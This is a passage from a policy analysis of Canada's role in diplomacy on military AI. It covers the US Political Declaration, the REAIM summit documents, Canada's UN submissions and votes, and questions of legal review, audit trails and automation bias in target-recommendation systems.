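If the warehouse qualifies as a military target, the commander still has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take all feasible precautions. Under West's test, the commander may not rely on the system unless it can make these assessments at least as well as the people in the chain of command could in that situation. A commander who relies on a system that fails this test violates the law even if no civilian dies. If the system is better than the staff, the duty of precaution requires commanders to use it when feasible.

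The test is sensible, but a commander cannot apply it alone, because someone must already have measured how often the system and the human analysts make mistakes in conditions like those of the town. "Appropriate care" therefore depends largely on the testing measures, which were the responsibility of the American and Bahraini group. Time is also a problem, because staff can learn the system's general error rate before an operation but must examine the surroundings of each target afresh.

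West's remedies are predictability, training and discipline. West says units should limit where and how long they use a system, watch it while it runs, and review its performance afterwards. Soldiers should practise overruling it. If something goes wrong, the commander must investigate and punish any wrongdoing.

West also advises the group not to dwell on how much human involvement each use of AI needs, because she thinks the law can hold people accountable wherever the human is in relation to the loop. This advice is in tension with the in-the-loop rule in the AI Strategy, which the same department published that year. Even if West is right about liability, the department may be right to keep its rule, because a court can only act after a strike, whereas an officer who has to approve the strike, and has time to check, might prevent a mistake.

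### The Declaration after the change of government in Washington

Palayer and Bruun counted 58 endorsers of the Declaration by the end of 2024. The process stopped after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security. It reports that participants had held only one plenary and set up the working groups, so the conference planned for 2025 seems not to have taken place.

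American statements changed as well. In a text dated 27 October 2025, the United States (2025) told the UN that it still set the "global gold standard for responsible military use of AI", but called efforts to control AI through global bodies counterproductive. That December it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI that Canada co-sponsored. The vote was 167 to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also opposed (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Only Russia and North Korea had opposed the previous year's version. The United States also voted against the annual resolution on autonomous weapons, which it had supported in 2024, as did the other four states and Belarus. Canada did not oppose it. In February 2026 the United States declined to endorse the document from the third REAIM summit (Dawn, *US,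 China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, 2026).

Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) describes the overall American shift as one from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist position. The Pentagon has meanwhile been adopting AI quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements in May 2026 with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. Rapid adoption does not by itself breach the Declaration, which governs how armed forces use AI but does not limit how much they use. The Pentagon also adopted its AI ethics principles during Trump's first term. American forces may well go on testing and reviewing their systems much as before, while their government has lost interest in doing so as part of an international project.

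There is no public sign that the United States has formally withdrawn its endorsement, and Canada's still stands. The text does not prevent Canada and Portugal from continuing their group without the Americans. But the State Department convened the meeting and recruited the endorsers, and the Declaration has no secretariat or schedule to keep it going once the United States lost interest.

### Shared practice or a substitute for a treaty

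Supporters of such declarations value their speed. This one gathered 45 endorsers within nine months of its launch, while the CCW had been discussing autonomous weapons for about a decade without agreeing on a definition. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that broad wording was a strength because many countries could easily accept it (CNAS, 2023). The meetings also gave countries practical help. In March 2024 the Pentagon presented its online Responsible AI Toolkit, which a smaller defence ministry could borrow from instead of writing its own tests and checklists.

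A declaration that requires little of its endorsers is easy to agree to but will change little. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) makes that group's view clear in its title. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* reports that an official of Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration an attempt to undermine work towards a treaty. That suspicion is plausible, since even West, who supports the Declaration, describes it as an effort to move discussion away from whether to ban autonomous weapons or write new law for them.

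There is less evidence that the Declaration worked that way. The United States opposed a binding treaty years before it wrote the Declaration, and Russia, the other main obstacle in the CCW, never endorsed it. Governments that did endorse it still asked for more. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, and at least 18 of them, including Austria, France and Germany, had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023. The 42 states left open whether the instrument should be binding. Portugal, which shared the accountability group with Canada, signed their statement, but Canada did not.

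## The REAIM summits and Canada's statements at the UN

The Netherlands began the REAIM summits in 2023 with South Korea's support. Because the United States never ran them, they could continue after it lost interest in the Political Declaration. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the Dutch wanted a discussion that went beyond autonomous weapons and included companies and researchers as well as governments. They did not invite Russia, because it had invaded Ukraine. JIIA's *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart* (2026), a comment from a Japanese foreign-policy institute, describes the summits as a pragmatic alternative led by middle powers, without treaty negotiations. That format ought to suit Canada, which is also a middle power.

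### The Hague, 2023

Shortly before the first summit, Project Ploughshares complained in *Will Canada step up its diplomatic efforts on military AI?* that several states were eager to write the norms for military AI and that Canada did not seem to be one of them.

The summit produced a 25-point Call to Action. Courthouse News reported that 60 countries had joined it, including the United States and China, while 20 others that attended had not. The published text does not list the countries that endorsed it (REAIM, 2023). The evidence that Canada did comes from Global News' *Canada plans to use AI in military*, which reported the following year that Canada had supported the document. A press report is weaker evidence than an official list, but there is little reason to doubt this one, since Canada endorsed the more demanding Political Declaration within nine months.

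Much of the Call to Action describes shared concerns. Its endorsers say they will work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions. They accept that an armed force may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly and may cause accidental harm if it doesn't test AI properly first. They also ask for human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", and support more research on how people and machines work together, a subject DRDC had studied for years.

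The Call to Action also invites states to write national strategies on responsible military AI. Canada published one in 2024, but the Call to Action had little influence on it, because the department had finished a draft by mid-2022.

### Seoul, 2024

Lee reports in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military* that 96 countries sent government representatives to the second summit, in September 2024. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 states in support of the resulting Blueprint for Action. The list included Canada, the United States, Britain, France and Germany, but not Russia or Israel. China, which had joined the Call to Action, did not endorse the Blueprint.

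The Blueprint gave more practical guidance than its predecessor. It states that "responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines", calls for safeguards against malfunctions and biased data, and says people should be able to understand and explain what an AI system produces. It is non-binding, and RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, argued that it would achieve little unless countries committed resources to carrying it out.

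Bill Blair, then Canada's defence minister, said at the summit that Canada wanted AI to "improve the work of our military personnel but not to replace it". Global News reported that he also said humans would "always remain at the forefront of significant decisions".

The second remark covers more than the 2017 promise, since many significant military decisions, such as whom to promote or which wounded soldier to fly out first, involve no lethal force. It is also vaguer. "At the forefront" is not a term from Canadian policy or the law of armed conflict, and it could fairly describe an officer who approves hundreds of computer-generated targets in a shift. Blair's speech did not replace the stricter in-the-loop rule in the AI Strategy, which his department had published earlier that year. The speech is better evidence of the government's general attitude than of any new limit.

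### A Coruña, 2026

The third summit's document, Pathways to Action, comes closer to a set of instructions. Its provisions are easiest to follow through a hypothetical example in which the Canadian forces want to buy a decision-support system that recommends targets.

Under the text REAIM published, testing should be part of procurement, and the forces should use an AI system for the purposes it was tested for. The people who will work with the system should take part in its development. Before they use it on operations, they and their commanders should have structured training and familiarisation to learn its uses and limits. The state should consider a risk assessment and update it as the system or the threat changes.

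The document says lawyers should review "weapons, means, and methods of warfare enabled by AI". This adds nothing to Canada's obligations under Article 36, and it does not resolve the old uncertainty over whether software that only recommends targets needs review. Such software is not obviously a weapon, so a government could call it an office tool and skip the review. The better reading is that a system that changes how an army chooses its targets is part of a method of warfare.

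Once the system is in service, the forces should keep audit trails, meaning records that let an investigator reconstruct what the software recommended, on what data, and who accepted it. They should also have a way to report incidents. Pathways to Action holds states and individuals responsible, "rather than machines and algorithms", for what they do and what they fail to do. The records make that responsibility enforceable. If a strike hits a shelter and nobody logged the recommendation, an inquiry can't determine whether the officer was careless or the classifier was faulty.

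For Canada, the most useful paragraph of Pathways to Action is the one on human judgement. It says decision-support systems should support human judgement, not replace it, and that human involvement should be "appropriate" given the operational setting, the function, the technology, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue. Canada has used the word "appropriate" since 2017, and its own list of factors is similar but leaves out fatigue. Pathways to Action sets no threshold for appropriate involvement, but it gives a critic better grounds for saying that a tired officer with 90 seconds per target does not meet the standard.

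The document also warns that AI capabilities may advance faster than the methods for checking them, and it mentions artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Its main weakness is that the endorsing states only "invite" all concerned, including themselves, to follow its recommendations, so a government could ignore every one without breaking a commitment.

### Endorsing without the United States

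Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed the document on 5 February 2026. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing joint texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said others were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

Canada is among the 45 names on Spain's later list, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). The list is undated and does not separate the original 35 from the ten added later, so Canada may have signed at the summit or afterwards.

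Canada is one of 24 countries on the list that belong to NATO, which had 32 members by late 2026. Poland and the three Baltic states are not on the list, though Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, are. Of the four countries with which DRDC shares research under the Technical Cooperation Program, Australia and Britain endorsed, but New Zealand and the United States did not.

The American absence matters most for equipment. Canada is buying F-35 fighters and MQ-9B drones from American companies. Canadian officials need technical information to test the software in these aircraft or keep a useful audit trail, but the manufacturers hold that information and the American government may restrict it. The United States has made no promise under Pathways to Action to help Canada get it. Canada can ask for access in its contracts, and it has more bargaining power before it signs them.

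In joint operations, a Canadian officer may receive a target recommendation from an American system and have no right to see the records behind it. The gap between Canadian and American practice may still be modest, because the Pentagon has its own rules on testing and legal review. The United States also endorsed the two earlier summit documents, which Canadian diplomats can still cite. Just Security notes that the United States has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

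In The Hague and Seoul, Canada endorsed the same texts as the United States, which made it hard to tell whether it did so from conviction or from loyalty to its ally. Canada's endorsement of the A Coruña text, which the United States did not endorse, is better evidence of conviction. That evidence is still modest, because the text commits states to little and Britain, France, Germany and Japan endorsed it too.

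### What Canada told the UN in 2025

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN. On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted their resolution 79/239, the Assembly's first on AI in the military domain, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. States then sent their views for a report by the secretary-general. Canada's contribution is about two pages long.

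In its submission, the Government of Canada lists six principles for the whole life of an AI system: lawfulness, accountability, transparency, reliability, governability and equity. NATO's 2021 AI strategy also has six, and four of them are nearly the same. The other two are "explainability and traceability" in place of transparency, and "bias mitigation" in place of equity. NATO's wording is more exact than "transparency" because it means people should be able to follow how a system reached its result and find the records. Equity is a wider aim than bias mitigation, since software can be free of statistical errors and still serve an unfair purpose, but engineers can test for bias more easily than for equity. Canada does not define its six terms in the submission, so the NATO versions are probably the better guide to what Canadian forces would have to do.

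Canada also affirms the "centrality of maintaining human control and oversight". This wording is firmer than "appropriate human involvement" and applies to all military AI, not only to lethal force. But the phrase appears only in passing, so it is weak evidence of Canada's position. A few months later, in its working paper on autonomous weapons, Canada asked for meaningful human control only "where it is required".

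As examples, Canada's submission suggests using AI to predict fires and floods, map food shortages, anticipate the movement of refugees and reduce civilian casualties. Only the last has much to do with fighting. The submission does not discuss software that recommends targets, although such software was already in use in several wars.

Canada's main worry is that most states will follow international norms but some will not, which could lead to an "asymmetric AI arms race". At A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called a similar problem a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them if their adversaries do not.

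How serious Canada's worry is depends on the rule. An army that learns from testing that a program mistakes tractors for tanks is better off whatever its enemy does. But an army that gives its officers ten minutes to examine each target acts more slowly than one that gives them ten seconds, and may be worse off for it. Most of Pathways to Action concerns testing, training and record-keeping, which take money and some time but seldom cause a state to lose a battle. Canada's worry is a poor reason to delay these measures, though it is a reason for caution about limits on speed.

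Canada hoped that future resolutions would go further on automation bias and operators' overreliance on AI. This is the most distinctive request in the submission, and it falls within DRDC's research on trust in machines. The submission does not mention DRDC, and the idea could have come from elsewhere, since the Political Declaration had already named automation bias. Pathways to Action, which Canada endorsed the next year, does not use the term but addresses some of the causes, such as fatigue, poor training and badly designed screens.

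Canada also asked that later resolutions weigh the benefits of sharing technology against the need to keep sensitive capabilities from adversaries. These aims are in tension because poorer countries want help with AI, and Canada warns in the submission that unequal access could harm peace and security.

### The votes of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, Canada told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that it was "once again fully supportive" of the Dutch and Korean resolution (Global Affairs Canada, *Statement by Canada*, 2025). Canada welcomed more discussion of military AI and thanked the sponsors for keeping the cost down, but it did not repeat its request about automation bias.

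The Assembly adopted the new text, which Canada co-sponsored, as resolution 80/58 on 1 December. The resolution's main practical effect was a three-day meeting. The United Nations press service does not list Canada among the states that opposed it or abstained, so Canada almost certainly voted in favour. The U.S. government, explaining its vote against, said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI".

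The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that many participants feared AI would speed up combat and leave less time for informed human judgment. Their proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and the participants agreed on little beyond continuing to talk. According to Just Security, most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, and many favoured a working group. Neither account mentions a Canadian contribution.

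On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution with 171 votes in favour. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use of AI. Canada supported the earlier versions and probably voted for this one, but Nguyen does not give a roll call that would confirm it.

Canada also differed with Washington on civilian AI that autumn. In September it joined a statement by 20 countries calling for stronger oversight of the technology, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

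### Has Canada sat on the sidelines?

Branka Marijan told MPs that Canada had "sat on the sidelines" in the talks on autonomous weapons and hadn't "really contributed much". She was more hopeful about the summits. In the same answer, published on openparliament.ca, she said Canada could play a much larger part and "could certainly be a leader in that sphere working with our allies", and that taking part would help the country write its own defence policy.

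Her charge about autonomous weapons was fair for the years she had in mind. Her group's article of early 2023 described Canada as largely silent in the CCW, rarely making statements or questioning the experts, and said it had never released a formal position. The point about a formal position is now out of date, because Canada set out its views to the UN in 2024 and sent the CCW a working paper in 2025. Canada now speaks more often on the subject but has made few new commitments.

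Canada has taken part in diplomacy on military AI in general. It has very probably endorsed all three summit documents, and it sent a minister to Seoul, answered the UN's request for views and backed the resolutions, even after the United States turned against them. But dozens of countries endorsed the same texts, so endorsement shows Canada's position and is little evidence of its influence. Other states did more to shape the process. The Netherlands and South Korea wrote the resolutions, Spain hosted the third summit, and Kenya will host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. Canada's one clear leadership role, co-leading the Political Declaration's accountability group with Portugal, has produced no published result.

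In 2025, Canadian observers still described leadership as a future possibility. Salt (2025), drawing on a conference of officials, officers and companies, wrote in *Reflections on Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Defence* that Canada "may have the opportunity to play a greater role" at REAIM. He also reported a concern that, without clear guidelines, commanders would have to work out for themselves whether a particular use of AI is acceptable.

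Marijan's advice to lead alongside allies has become harder to follow now that the most powerful ally has withdrawn. Hiebert, however, argues in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that middle powers must speak up for responsible use because the major military powers are losing interest. Canada could easily do so by sharing how it conducts legal reviews, as Pathways to Action encourages states to do. The structured dialogue would also be a natural place for a Canadian paper on automation bias, which Canada asked other states to address.
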